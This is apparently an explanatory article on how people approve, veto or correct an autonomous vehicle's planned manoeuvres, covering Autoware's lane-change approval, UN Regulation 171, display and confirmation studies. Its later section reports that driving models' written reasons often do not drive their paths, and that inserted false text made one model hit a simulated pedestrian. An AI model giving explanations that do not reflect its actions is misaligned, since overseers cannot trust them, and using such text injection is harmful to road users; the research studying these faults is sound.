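# Human oversight of an autonomous vehicle's planned actions through a user interface

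## Where a person can step in between a vehicle's plan and its action

A self-driving or driver-assistance system repeatedly chooses what to do next, such as whether to change lanes, pass a stopped bus, or enter a junction where the traffic lights are not working. Human oversight of planned actions means that the system shows such a choice to a person, who can approve, reject or correct it, or answer a question about it, before or while the vehicle acts. The person may be behind the wheel, in the back seat, or at a desk in another city. The interface may be a dashboard message that the driver confirms with the indicator stalk, or a camera picture with a yes-or-no question next to it.

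How long the person has to answer and what the vehicle does if no answer comes distinguish these arrangements more than anything on the screen. Both depend on how the driving software works, as the example of a lane change shows.

### One lane change, from sensing to steering

Driving software usually has separate stages for sensing, predicting what other road users will do, planning, and controlling the steering and speed, in that order. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into three steps. Route planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning chooses between actions such as following, yielding and changing lanes, and trajectory planning computes the exact path and speed for the next few seconds. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), software with separate stages relies mostly on hand-written rules for path planning,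 and these often adapt poorly to the variety of real roads. This is one reason to keep a person available to step in.

Autoware, an open-source driving platform, illustrates these stages well because its developers publish the design in detail, including the points where a person can step in. According to Autoware's *Lane Change design*, the lane-change module starts when the car is in a lane that leads away from its destination, provided that the lane marking permits crossing and no junction, crosswalk or traffic light is too close. The car turns on its indicator. The module has 50 milliseconds to generate candidate paths by varying how long the car prepares and how hard it accelerates forwards and sideways.

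The software then checks whether each candidate path is valid and safe. A path is valid if it fits the road, with enough length left to complete the change, and safe if it also keeps clear of where the software predicts other vehicles will go. A person can first step in after these checks, because the conditions for starting include an operator's approval of the candidate path. Autoware publishes the path before the car takes it, so an interface can show it on a screen and the person can interrupt. Autoware's *Planning component design* does not specify who this operator is. It could be an engineer in a prototype or a remote operator who connects in an emergency.

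At this point, an operator can make the vehicle less safe as well as safer. The operator can stop a path that passed both tests, or force through a valid path that failed the safety test, which the software would never start on its own. Near the end of a lane, the software may also offer a fallback path whose safety it does not ensure, and that path can start only if the operator forces approval.

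Once the path has its approval, the car spends up to four seconds preparing, still in its own lane, while it adjusts its speed. Then it moves across. With Autoware's default limits on sideways acceleration and jerk, a shift of 3.5 metres works out at six to seven seconds. The software keeps checking the path all the while, and what it can do about a problem depends on where the car is:

- During preparation it can cancel, and the car simply carries on in its lane.
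- Once the car has begun to turn away, a snap back to the old path would mean abrupt steering, so the software computes a separate return path.
- Later still, the car can no longer return safely. It completes the change, and other modules decide whether it should cruise or stop.

The software determines which case applies by comparing the car's outline with the lane boundary, both now and a moment ahead. An operator's order to cancel triggers the same process, so if the order comes late, the car can do only what its position still allows.

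The planner outputs a trajectory, usually covering ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. A separate validation stage checks it, and Autoware's trajectory follower turns it into control commands, computed on a fixed timer. No person approves the trajectory or the commands at this stage, but a person in the driver's seat can still take control. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving driver assistance systems, counts any intervention through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering as a driver override.

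Some software doesn't divide planning into steps where a person can approve a specific manoeuvre. Autoware also offers a learned planner that produces the trajectory itself, with route planning before it and validation after it. The lane-change module, where a person can give approval, is part of the rule-based planner. A learned system can still display its trajectory, but another program has to recognise a lane change in it before a person can approve or reject the change.

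### Seconds for a manoeuvre, milliseconds for a trajectory

The standards body SAE (2021) divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort covers the choice of destination and route, tactical effort covers whether and when to overtake or change lanes, and operational effort covers split-second corrections of steering and speed. Human review fits the tactical level. There is no time for it at the operational level, where human drivers don't deliberate about their own corrections either.

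A person has little time to step in before a vehicle acts on its plan. In an older design by TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, the lane-change planner puts out its path ten times a second. The driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs at twenty cycles a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each, and sensing takes about 16 of them. *Beyond Planning* also reports that the driving score collapsed when sensing slowed to five updates a second and the vehicle held each command unchanged in between. Even a fifth of a second was too long a delay, and a person needs more time than that to read a screen, think and press a button.

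Reviewing every update would also be mostly pointless. A planner that updates ten times a second produces forty versions of its plan during four seconds of preparation, and they may not differ in any way that matters. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a planner called FrenetiX, which computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would still work. The researchers' test tool adds up the distances between the old and new trajectories and counts a change of plan only if the total exceeds a threshold.

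An interface for people also needs to filter the vehicle's planned actions, usually by manoeuvre. UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change in trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Manoeuvres can still be counted in different ways, which changes how many questions the person is asked. Under the UN definition, a lane change and a junction that follow closely and serve one tactical goal can count as a single manoeuvre, and so as one question. In Autoware's *Cooperation*, two lane changes and a left turn on the way to a destination are three separate decisions, each with its own identification number, so the person is asked three times.

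Even for a manoeuvre, the seconds are not plentiful. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, asked whether an air traffic controller alerted by automation would have time to drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, decide, and then communicate with the aircraft. A driver or remote assistant has much the same list to get through. Autoware's preparation time also shrinks while the approval is pending. In seconds, the rule is:

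preparation time = max(4 − time the indicator has been on, 2)

The vehicle has four seconds to prepare if the reviewer approves its plan immediately, but only two if the reviewer takes two seconds or longer. At a steady 54 km/h, it travels 60 metres in four seconds and 30 in two. Autoware's developers warn that a shorter preparation leaves a smaller window for cancelling, so a reviewer who hesitates before approving has less time to reconsider.

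### Who does the reviewing

Three kinds of people can use the interface, and the levels of driving automation mostly serve to tell them apart. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

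At SAE Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises it, watching the road, correcting the system and remaining responsible. The driver can judge the system's actions using the view through the windscreen, the mirrors and the memory of the last few minutes of traffic, but might not do so. SAE's levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, and a driver who neglects the road still has that role. A Level 2 label therefore does not guarantee that anyone is checking what the system does.

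An automated driving system at SAE Level 3 or higher performs the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within set conditions. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat must still be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, everyone on board is a passenger, which SAE defines as a user with no role in operating the vehicle.

Passengers with no role in driving can still have some influence over what the vehicle does. A vehicle without driving controls may have an emergency stop lever that makes the system either perform a safe stop or halt in its path. Where there is a steering wheel, a passenger may ask to drive, and the system may delay the handover, for instance in a tight curve. Passengers may also have preferences about overtaking. But they have no duty to pay attention, so a design that needs their answer will sometimes have to wait for someone who is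 asleep.

A remote assistant helps a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation its software cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant recognises the object on camera as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The software still does all the driving, whereas in remote driving a person steers or brakes in real time. Remote assistants often have more time than a driver, since the vehicle may already have stopped. But they have less information, because they start helping only after an event and may not have seen what led up to it.

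### What silence means

Each of these people will sometimes fail to answer, and the vehicle then follows a default. The most useful way to sort the oversight arrangements is by that default.

In the simplest arrangement, the driver uses the indicator to command a lane change, and the system carries it out. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes an action and waits for the driver to approve it. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system announces the action and proceeds unless the driver vetoes it. UN Regulation 171 covers both kinds. A system may also act without proposing or announcing the action first, leaving the person to notice and override it. A driverless vehicle that cannot resolve a situation may stop and request human help.

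Three of these closely resemble levels on an older scale, the levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described for remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale later spread to aviation and other fields. In Sheridan's 2014 wording, the computer at level 5 carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it allows a "restricted time for human veto" and then acts. At level 7 it chooses, acts and necessarily informs the human.

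| Arrangement | Who starts the action | What silence means | Level on Sheridan's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person commands | The person | Nothing happens | No close match |
| The system proposes and waits | The person, by agreeing | The vehicle holds back | 5 |
| The system announces and proceeds | The system | The vehicle goes ahead | 6 |
| The system acts and the person can override | The system | The action continues | 7, if the system informs the person |
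| The vehicle stops and asks | The system stops; the person's answer restarts the vehicle | The vehicle waits | 5, for the restart |

Aviation describes the main divide as one between management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Level 5 is management by consent. Level 6 is the clearest case of management by exception. Level 7 also counts as management by exception if the pilot can still intervene, although the objection then comes after the action has started.

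Researchers disagree about how much such a scale helps designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it predicts human performance well enough to guide design, and question whether it offers useful input for highly automated systems at all. The scale works well enough for describing who may start which action, but experiments are needed to find out whether the person at level 5 or 6 will catch a bad plan.

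In Autoware, a policy in a settings file determines what happens when the operator neither approves nor rejects a lane change. If the policy is "required", the car keeps its lane. If it is "optional", the car follows the software's own decision, which may well be to change lanes. An explicit yes or no from the operator overrides that decision. The policy applies to the whole module, so changing it affects every lane change. Autoware's developers have not yet released the programming interface for this feature, so it shows how a default can work but provides no evidence of how people cope with one.

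Software cannot easily interpret a person's silence, because the person may agree, may be looking elsewhere, or may never have noticed the message. If the system waits for consent, an inattentive driver misses an exit, but if it acts unless the driver objects, that driver lets a bad plan through. Waiting is probably the better choice for an optional lane change on an open road.

Holding back can leave the car stuck, though. In Autoware's worked example, a car has moved over one lane and needs to move back before a left turn, but the software decides against it because of an obstacle. The car stays in its lane, stops before the junction and waits there until the operator forces the change. Doing nothing also has a different effect once the driver has agreed to a manoeuvre, because the car then carries on instead of keeping its lane. If the driver confirmed a gap that has since closed, they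 have to cancel or override.

A cautious default does not help if the remote assistant's answer is wrong. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. If the assistant had not replied, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, at least for a while. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March, before investigators had determined a probable cause.

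## Showing the planned action: content, timing and what people understand

The remote assistant in Austin had to check only whether a school bus had its signals on. A driver looking at a proposed lane change has to check whether the software has detected every car nearby, what it predicts those cars will do, and exactly where it is about to steer. No single display shows all of this, so the choice of display limits which mistakes a person can find. The display also affects how much people trust the car, and many experiments have measured trust without testing whether people notice mistakes.

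### What each display can reveal

| What the interface shows | An error it could reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | A cyclist on the road who is missing from the screen | Whether the plan takes the detected objects into account |
| Predicted paths of other road users | An oncoming car that the software expects to turn off, but which is going straight on | Anyone the sensors missed |
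| The intended path | A turn into the wrong street | The reason for the path, and anyone the sensors missed |
| The next manoeuvre | A lane change that the driver doesn't want | The exact path, the speed and the size of the gap |
| The reason | A false claim about the scene, such as a green light that is really red | Whether the planner used that reason |
| The system's uncertainty | A stretch of road where the software is near its limits | Mistakes that don't raise the computed uncertainty |

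If the sensors miss a pedestrian standing between two parked vans, the screen can show a clear road, a straight path and low uncertainty. These all agree because they come from the same faulty data, so only someone who looks at the road can tell that the pedestrian is missing from the screen. A wrong turn is easier to catch on the screen because the driver knows the destination and can see the line bend into the wrong street.

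Even if the screen did show the pedestrian, the car might not brake for her. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes two failures that can look the same to an observer. A driving model may not detect a hazard, or it may detect the hazard but plan a path that doesn't account for it. A box around the pedestrian rules out only the first. Brandt et al. (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, see a similar risk for remote assistants. Showing them the detected objects may help them understand the vehicle's status, but it can also give them a false sense of what the vehicle can do.

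Boxes also don't show which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the right. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter only if she stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. An interface could highlight only the objects that matter, but software is not yet good at identifying them. When the researchers had an AI model label the causes in 3,189 driving scenes, human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of them, most often because the model had marked something irrelevant as a cause.

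Predicted paths are the only display in the table that directly shows a wrong prediction, but people don't seem to like them. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that participants rated displays of predictions worse than displays of detected objects or planned manoeuvres. Participants who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), which summarises Colley's work, drawing the car's own path raised trust, while drawing other people's predicted paths raised cognitive load. A designer following these results would keep the car's path and drop the predictions, which would leave drivers no direct way to see when a prediction is wrong.

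### Getting the driver to notice

A dashboard can show a lot of detail, but the driver has to look down to read it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, warns that drivers busy with something else will probably miss changes on a display that needs their direct attention. A head-up display puts the message on the windscreen, closer to the driver's line of sight. With augmented reality, it can draw the planned path onto the view of the road. The driver can then compare the two without looking away, but will still miss the display while looking at a phone.

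A tone or a vibrating seat does reach that driver without drawing the eyes off the road, but neither can convey much information. In *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties*, Kunze et al. (2018) tested seat vibrations that signal rising uncertainty. Stronger vibrations worked well, as did long pulses with short breaks. Kunze et al. advise against using vibration to signal that uncertainty has fallen.

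Speech leaves the eyes free and can give a reason, but it takes time. At 150 words a minute, a seven-word sentence lasts nearly three seconds, and a driver who misses the start can't go back to it as they could with text. However, in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), explanations that helped people understand the current situation raised mental workload, especially when participants could only see them. These explanations still earned more trust than those that only named what was there or those that also projected what would happen next.

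It seems sensible to combine a tone or vibration, which gets the driver's attention, with a drawn path or a few words that the driver can then check against the road. Trust ratings are little help in choosing between visual displays. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared augmented reality, a head-up display and light bands in a virtual reality study with 20 people. Participants trusted the car more with any of these displays than with none, but their trust hardly differed between displays.

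### Before the action or after it

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what a car should tell its driver just before it brakes by itself. Sixty-four students, in four groups of 16, drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. The car braked automatically for sudden obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker, but the students otherwise drove it themselves. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking") and another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"). A third group heard both in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing.

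Drivers who heard only how the car was acting ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. However, road-edge crossings were the only one of six driving measures, which included collisions, on which the messages made a significant difference. Drivers also accepted the system more readily when they heard a reason. Those who heard the combined message steered most safely but, according to the researchers, were in the worst mood. The mood result is doubtful because the printed scores run the opposite way from the scale the researchers describe. The combined message was seven words long, so the car was probably braking before the voice had finished.

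In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing instead. Thirty-two people each took four simulated rides in a car that did all the driving. On one ride they heard no explanations. On the others, a voice explained each action seven seconds before the car acted, within a second afterwards, or seven seconds before asking the person to approve it. Participants gave the highest trust ratings to the ride with explanations before the action and no request for approval. Explanations did not significantly raise trust when the ratings for the rides with explanations before and after the action were averaged and compared with the ride without any. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the rides.

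When participants ranked the four rides by trust, they placed the ride that required their approval only about as high as the one with advance explanations. They also thought the car less intelligent when it needed their permission than when it explained its action and went ahead.

Neither experiment shows whether a message helps people catch a bad plan. The students' car braked for real obstacles, and every action in Du and colleagues' simulator was unexpected but reasonable, so nobody had a good reason to reject one. Each of the four rides also had its own three incidents, such as an oversized vehicle on one and unclear lane markings on another, so some of the difference in trust may come from the incidents.

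UN Regulation 171 requires some notice before a system-initiated manoeuvre, but longer notice isn't always better. At 54 km/h, a car covers 105 metres in seven seconds, and the gap it was going to move into may have closed by then. Some planners also don't plan that far ahead. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) report in *Drive the Thoughts* that Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, produces a 6.4-second trajectory. An interface could announce the model's lane changes seven seconds ahead only if another part of the software had already chosen the manoeuvre.

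### Trusting the car is not the same as checking it

*Feedback Strategies for Crowded Intersections in Automated Traffic* (Colley, Britten and colleagues, 2022) showed that people can trust a car more even when they are less able to check its plan. The study used online videos to compare nine kinds of visual feedback at a crowded intersection, with 226 participants. People felt safer and trusted the car more when the display hid the real traffic, either by removing the other vehicles from the scene or by showing a landscape instead, which makes planning errors impossible to spot.

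Other displays raise trust and could also help people check the car's plan. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 18 people, found that trust depended heavily on seeing the car's driving decisions and other road users, and less on information about the location. A driver could use that display to find mistakes, but higher trust doesn't show that anyone did. To find out, researchers have to include bad plans and measure how often people reject them.

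Du and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which the car explained a takeover request after making it. People felt they understood the reasons better, but they did not trust the car significantly more.

The evidence on uncertainty displays is more useful here because it covers what drivers did as well as how they felt. In *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), 34 people searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated automated car drove them along a motorway for 20 minutes. Fog changed the visibility in four steps, between about 1,000 and 90 metres. One group saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel that sped up linearly as visibility fell, which works out at 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats a minute for the four steps. Whenever the rate rose, the screen turned red for half a second. The automation failed once, and an alarm signalled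 the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

The drivers who saw the heartbeat were more aware of the situation before the failure and took over more safely. They also adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task. The trade-off was smaller in an earlier experiment by Helldin and others in 2013, which Kunze and colleagues describe. Drivers with a seven-bar uncertainty display could look away from the road for longer and still took over faster than drivers without it.

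The researchers tied the heartbeat to the fog, so it was accurate by design. Real software has to estimate its own uncertainty, and the estimate may be low on a clear day when the sensors have missed a pedestrian. An alarm also accompanied the failure, so the result shows that the display prepared drivers to respond to the alarm, but not whether they would have noticed a failure without one.

### Whether the displayed reason is the real one

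With a rule-based planner, the interface can take the reason for a decision directly from the planner's computation. If Autoware's lane-change module rejects a path because it fails the safety check, a message naming that check would be accurate, though incomplete.

It is harder to know whether the stated reason explains the planned action with a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both a written reason and a trajectory. Usually the model writes the text first and then uses it as one of the inputs for computing the trajectory. Some designs compute both from the same visual features because writing out the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models. In those designs, the trajectory does not have to depend on the text.

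A driver who can see the road can notice when a stated reason is false or when the car does something other than what the text describes. But the driver can't tell from the screen whether the planned path depends on the stated reason or only matches it. Researchers test this by changing the text inside the model and checking whether the path changes too.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found that planned paths barely depended on written reasoning in models the researchers trained. In a simulation where the car follows its own plans, a model with written reasoning scored 92.4 and one without it scored 92.6. A third version, with neither reasoning nor camera images, scored 92.5. The score fell to 79.2 only when the researchers removed data on the car's own speed, past positions and route. Replacing the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one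 from another scene left the score at 92.2. These models seem to have learned to extend the car's recent motion, with the reasoning as a by-product. However, the score can miss changes in the path, because a different path can be just as good.

Two studies from 2026 measured the shift itself. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rewrote the reasons of four existing models, for instance by swapping left and right. Any change of wording can disturb a model, so they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase produced:

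effect of the meaning = shift after a changed decision − shift after a paraphrase

In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the written decision moved the path by up to 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. Two research models, AutoVLA and ORION, needed some text to be present, but its meaning hardly mattered. Changing the decision moved their paths by only about 3 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras, on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved them by about 16 per cent as much.

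Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a similar result for ORION in a simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back in unchanged, and the path did not move. When they gave ORION a text it had written while braking, the predicted path shortened at 82 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect. The word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

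Yet ORION's text matched its driving in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's text matched less often, partly because it still called for slowing down when the car was already moving very slowly. But its text did influence its driving. When the researchers inserted a reason to brake for a car that wasn't there, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20 metres less over six seconds. A driver who judged the two models by how well their text matched their driving would mistakenly trust ORION's explanations more.

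If text can steer the car, false text can make it drive dangerously. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb, where Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time, and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator's images differ from the real ones on which Nvidia trained the model, which probably made the text more influential than it would be on a real road. The text's influence also seems to depend on the scene. When Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, the path did not change, but they tested only one scene.

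Studies also differ on how often Alpamayo 1.5 does what its text describes. Manalu and colleagues found that when the text said the car would go left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set. But because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, a small move to the left on a right-hand bend could count as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues judged by hand whether each path carried out the manoeuvre in its text. Among the reasons they had judged reliable, the match rate was much higher, at 74 per cent.

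Yu and colleagues checked whether 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 were true of the scene, safe and logical, and a third failed. Most failures were false claims about the scene, such as describing a car in the next lane as "directly ahead". Reasons for staying in lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42. Lane changes are the kind of manoeuvre that drivers are asked to approve through an interface. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may differ in everyday driving.

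A mismatch between text and path can be a useful warning. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor that flags mismatches. It caught most of the unsafe paths but also raised many false alarms. A person reviewing a plan is probably safer checking the drawn path than the sentence next to it, because the car follows the path.

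Developers can also train models to give more faithful reasons, but improving a model's driving is not enough to do this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after training by trial and error. The paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with a second program that scored whether each step of the reasoning fitted the scene, the previous step and the final path. By their measure, this made its reasoning 18 per cent more faithful than training on path accuracy alone, and 4 per cent more faithful than training that also rewarded a match between text and action. But a high score does not prove that the displayed reason is the real one, because a model can pass all of these checks and still compute its path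 in some other way.

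## Asking the driver to confirm a manoeuvre

In Du and colleagues' simulator, drivers trusted the car no more when it asked permission than when it explained the action in advance, so the main reason to have the driver confirm a manoeuvre is safety. The driver may notice something the car has missed, but only if they check the road in the few seconds before answering.

### From the proposal to the lane change

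Suppose a car on a motorway catches up with a slow lorry. If its driver assistance system has approval under UN Regulation 171, a driver-confirmed lane change goes through these steps:

1. The car finds a reason to change lanes. UNECE requires a "justifiable reason" for every proposal, and the lorry would presumably count.
2. The car checks the gap and the road markings. It must not propose a change that it knows would make others brake unreasonably or swerve, or one that crosses a line it may not cross.
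3. The car shows the proposal, at least as a specific visual signal, and waits.
4. The driver looks at the road and the mirrors.
5. The driver confirms.
6. The car checks again. It may start only if the new lane is clear and the reason still exists. It must also expect to drive stably in the new lane, to finish the change before coming to a standstill, and to stay within the system's limits.
7. The car indicates, normally for at least three seconds, and crosses the line. If a check fails, it stays in its lane.

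The car cannot fully verify step 4. It is not allowed to start the manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is inattentive, or while it is warning the driver to pay attention. But a driver can pass both checks without having looked at the gap.

If the driver doesn't answer, the car may not start the manoeuvre. If the lane is about to end, the driver then has to change lanes without the system.

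A late answer is harder to deal with because UNECE requires the system to give the driver "sufficient time" to confirm, but doesn't specify how long that is or when a proposal lapses. The manufacturer chooses the timing and explains it to the approval authority. The checks in step 6 apply whenever the driver answers. If the driver confirms after the lorry has taken an exit, the car must stay in its lane because there is no longer a reason to change.

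The gap can also close after the driver has agreed. The car must then cancel the lane change and, if the indicator is already on, inform the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Once the indicator is on, the car has seven seconds to start crossing the line, or longer where national traffic rules allow it.

The regulation's limits on braking make it possible to work out how much room a slow answer costs. A vehicle coming up from behind should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line. (This becomes 1.4 seconds if the car has not had a full view of the vehicle for at least a second while moving sideways.) The vehicle should also never get closer than the distance the car travels in one second. At steady speeds, this means:

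smallest gap = car's speed × 1 s + speed difference × 0.4 s + (speed difference)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²)

A proposed lane change can become unsuitable while the driver is checking the mirrors. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another is approaching from behind at 130 km/h, the gap must be at least 43 metres when the first car starts to cross. Until then, the gap shrinks by more than 8 metres every second. With three seconds allowed for the indicator, it has to be nearly 90 metres when the proposal appears if the driver answers in 2.5 seconds, and about 150 metres if the driver takes ten. For driver-confirmed lane changes, the system must also aim not to make the approaching vehicle brake at all unless the traffic situation requires it, which takes still more room.

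These conditions come from the original version of the regulation, in force since September 2024. A first series of amendments took effect in September 2025, according to the Spanish text of the regulation, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a second series among the changes its committee adopted that month.

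### What each kind of confirmation proves

UNECE does not prescribe which control the driver uses to confirm a manoeuvre. A confirmation is evidence only that the driver did what the control required, and different controls require different actions.

| Confirmation | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator stalk | The driver chose a direction, with the movement drivers already use for changing lanes | Whether the driver looked that way first |
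| Button on the steering wheel | The driver agreed to something | Whether the driver read the proposal or checked the road |
| Touchscreen | The driver probably looked at the screen | Whether the driver also looked at the road |
| Spoken answer | The driver probably heard or read the question | Where the driver was looking |
| Mirror glance | The driver's eyes turned to the mirror | Whether the driver noticed what was in it, and whether the look meant yes |

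In 2023, BMW introduced a feature in its 5 Series that lets the driver confirm a lane change by glancing at the exterior mirror. It works at up to 130 km/h, and the driver can still use the indicator stalk instead, according to BMW's *Intelligent technology underpins a new driving experience*. Small (2023) reported in *The New BMW Allows You to Change Lanes Only Using Your Eyes* that the car may suggest a change because it is approaching a slower car or because its lane is ending. The latest version is approved under UN Regulation 171, and BMW is extending it to more than 20 countries (BMW, 2026).

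The glance comes closest to proving that the driver checked, because looking is part of checking. But a camera measures only where the eyes point, and UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. A glance can also be too short to be useful. Under UNECE's rules for attention warnings, a driver who has looked away can count as visually engaged again after looking back for only 200 milliseconds. In that time, the car approaching at 130 km/h in the earlier example comes less than two metres closer, which is probably too little for anyone to judge its speed. BMW's announcements don't specify how long the driver must look.

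Drivers also look in the mirror to decide whether to change lanes. If that look counts as confirmation, a driver who sees a fast car coming has already agreed to the manoeuvre, and has to cancel it or rely on the car's second check. With the stalk, the driver can look first and then confirm. Every car approved under UN Regulation 171 has to monitor the driver's gaze, so a manufacturer could accept confirmation from the stalk only after the driver has looked in the mirror.

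The proposal also takes some of the driver's visual attention. UNECE requires a visual signal, but its attention rules do not count the dashboard as an area relevant to driving. A driver who reads the proposal there therefore counts as looking away from the road, although the car doesn't have to issue a warning until five seconds have passed.

BMW's customers have driven more than 200 million kilometres hands-free with the system, which the company presents as evidence of its reliability. The figure covers all hands-free driving, so it doesn't show how many lane changes drivers confirmed or how often they should have refused.

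### When the driver can see further than the car

The case for asking drivers is strong when they can see something that the car cannot. On a two-lane country road, a slow vehicle ahead blocks the car's sensors, but the driver may be able to see further, particularly on a bend or a slope. *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) tested whether drivers could supply the missing information. UN Regulation 171 would not allow a driver assistance system to overtake this way, because it forbids changing into a lane for oncoming traffic and requires sensors with enough range for every manoeuvre, however much the driver can see. The study instead simulated a more highly automated car, whose driver was free to do other things.

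Thirty-two drivers, with an average age of 24, did a memory task on a touchscreen while the simulated car drove itself. Whenever the car caught up with a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h, the screen replaced the task with the question "Would you like to overtake?" Participants approved either with one tap or by holding down a button until the car had reached the other lane, which took two to three seconds. They could cancel by tapping again or lifting their finger. The car's sensors had a better view as it moved out, so the car could also cancel and return to its lane if it detected an oncoming vehicle.

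Each driver first completed 12 trials in which the road was clear when they were asked to confirm the manoeuvre. They typically approved after about 2.4 seconds. In the next trial, without warning, a car was approaching at 100 km/h from 246 metres away. The two cars would have passed each other after about five seconds, so the drivers only had to wait that long.

Only 8 of the 32 did. Four others approved too early but cancelled in time. The car had to turn back on its own for the remaining 20, and twice for seven of them.

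The set-up encouraged mistakes, so these results are weaker evidence against driver approval than they appear. The researchers kept the car only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle to restrict the view, and several drivers complained about this. The earlier trials had also taught the drivers to expect a clear road. Walch and colleagues suspect that some drivers relied on the car to prevent a collision and kept approving until it accepted. One participant said she had tried approving and cancelling to see whether anything was coming.

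The driver and the car partly made up for each other's weaknesses. When the driver approved the manoeuvre, the oncoming car was typically 170 to 190 metres away in cases where the driver then cancelled in time, and less than 90 metres away in cases where the car had to step in. Drivers could see distant traffic that the sensors could not detect, and the sensors detected nearby traffic quickly. But in one case the oncoming car was less than half a metre away when the system intervened, so the car's check is not a safe substitute for a careful driver.

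Walch and colleagues recommend the hold button because drivers cancelled sooner with it, after a median of 0.12 seconds compared with 2.04 seconds for tapping. This evidence is weak because it comes from only five cancellations with the hold button and three with tapping. The researchers had discarded four other hold-button cancellations, which came after 0.15 seconds on average, because the touchscreen had probably lost track of the finger. A cancellation after 0.12 seconds could easily have the same cause. Still, one driver reported lifting his finger by reflex when the oncoming car startled him, and thought a second tap would have occurred to him far too late.

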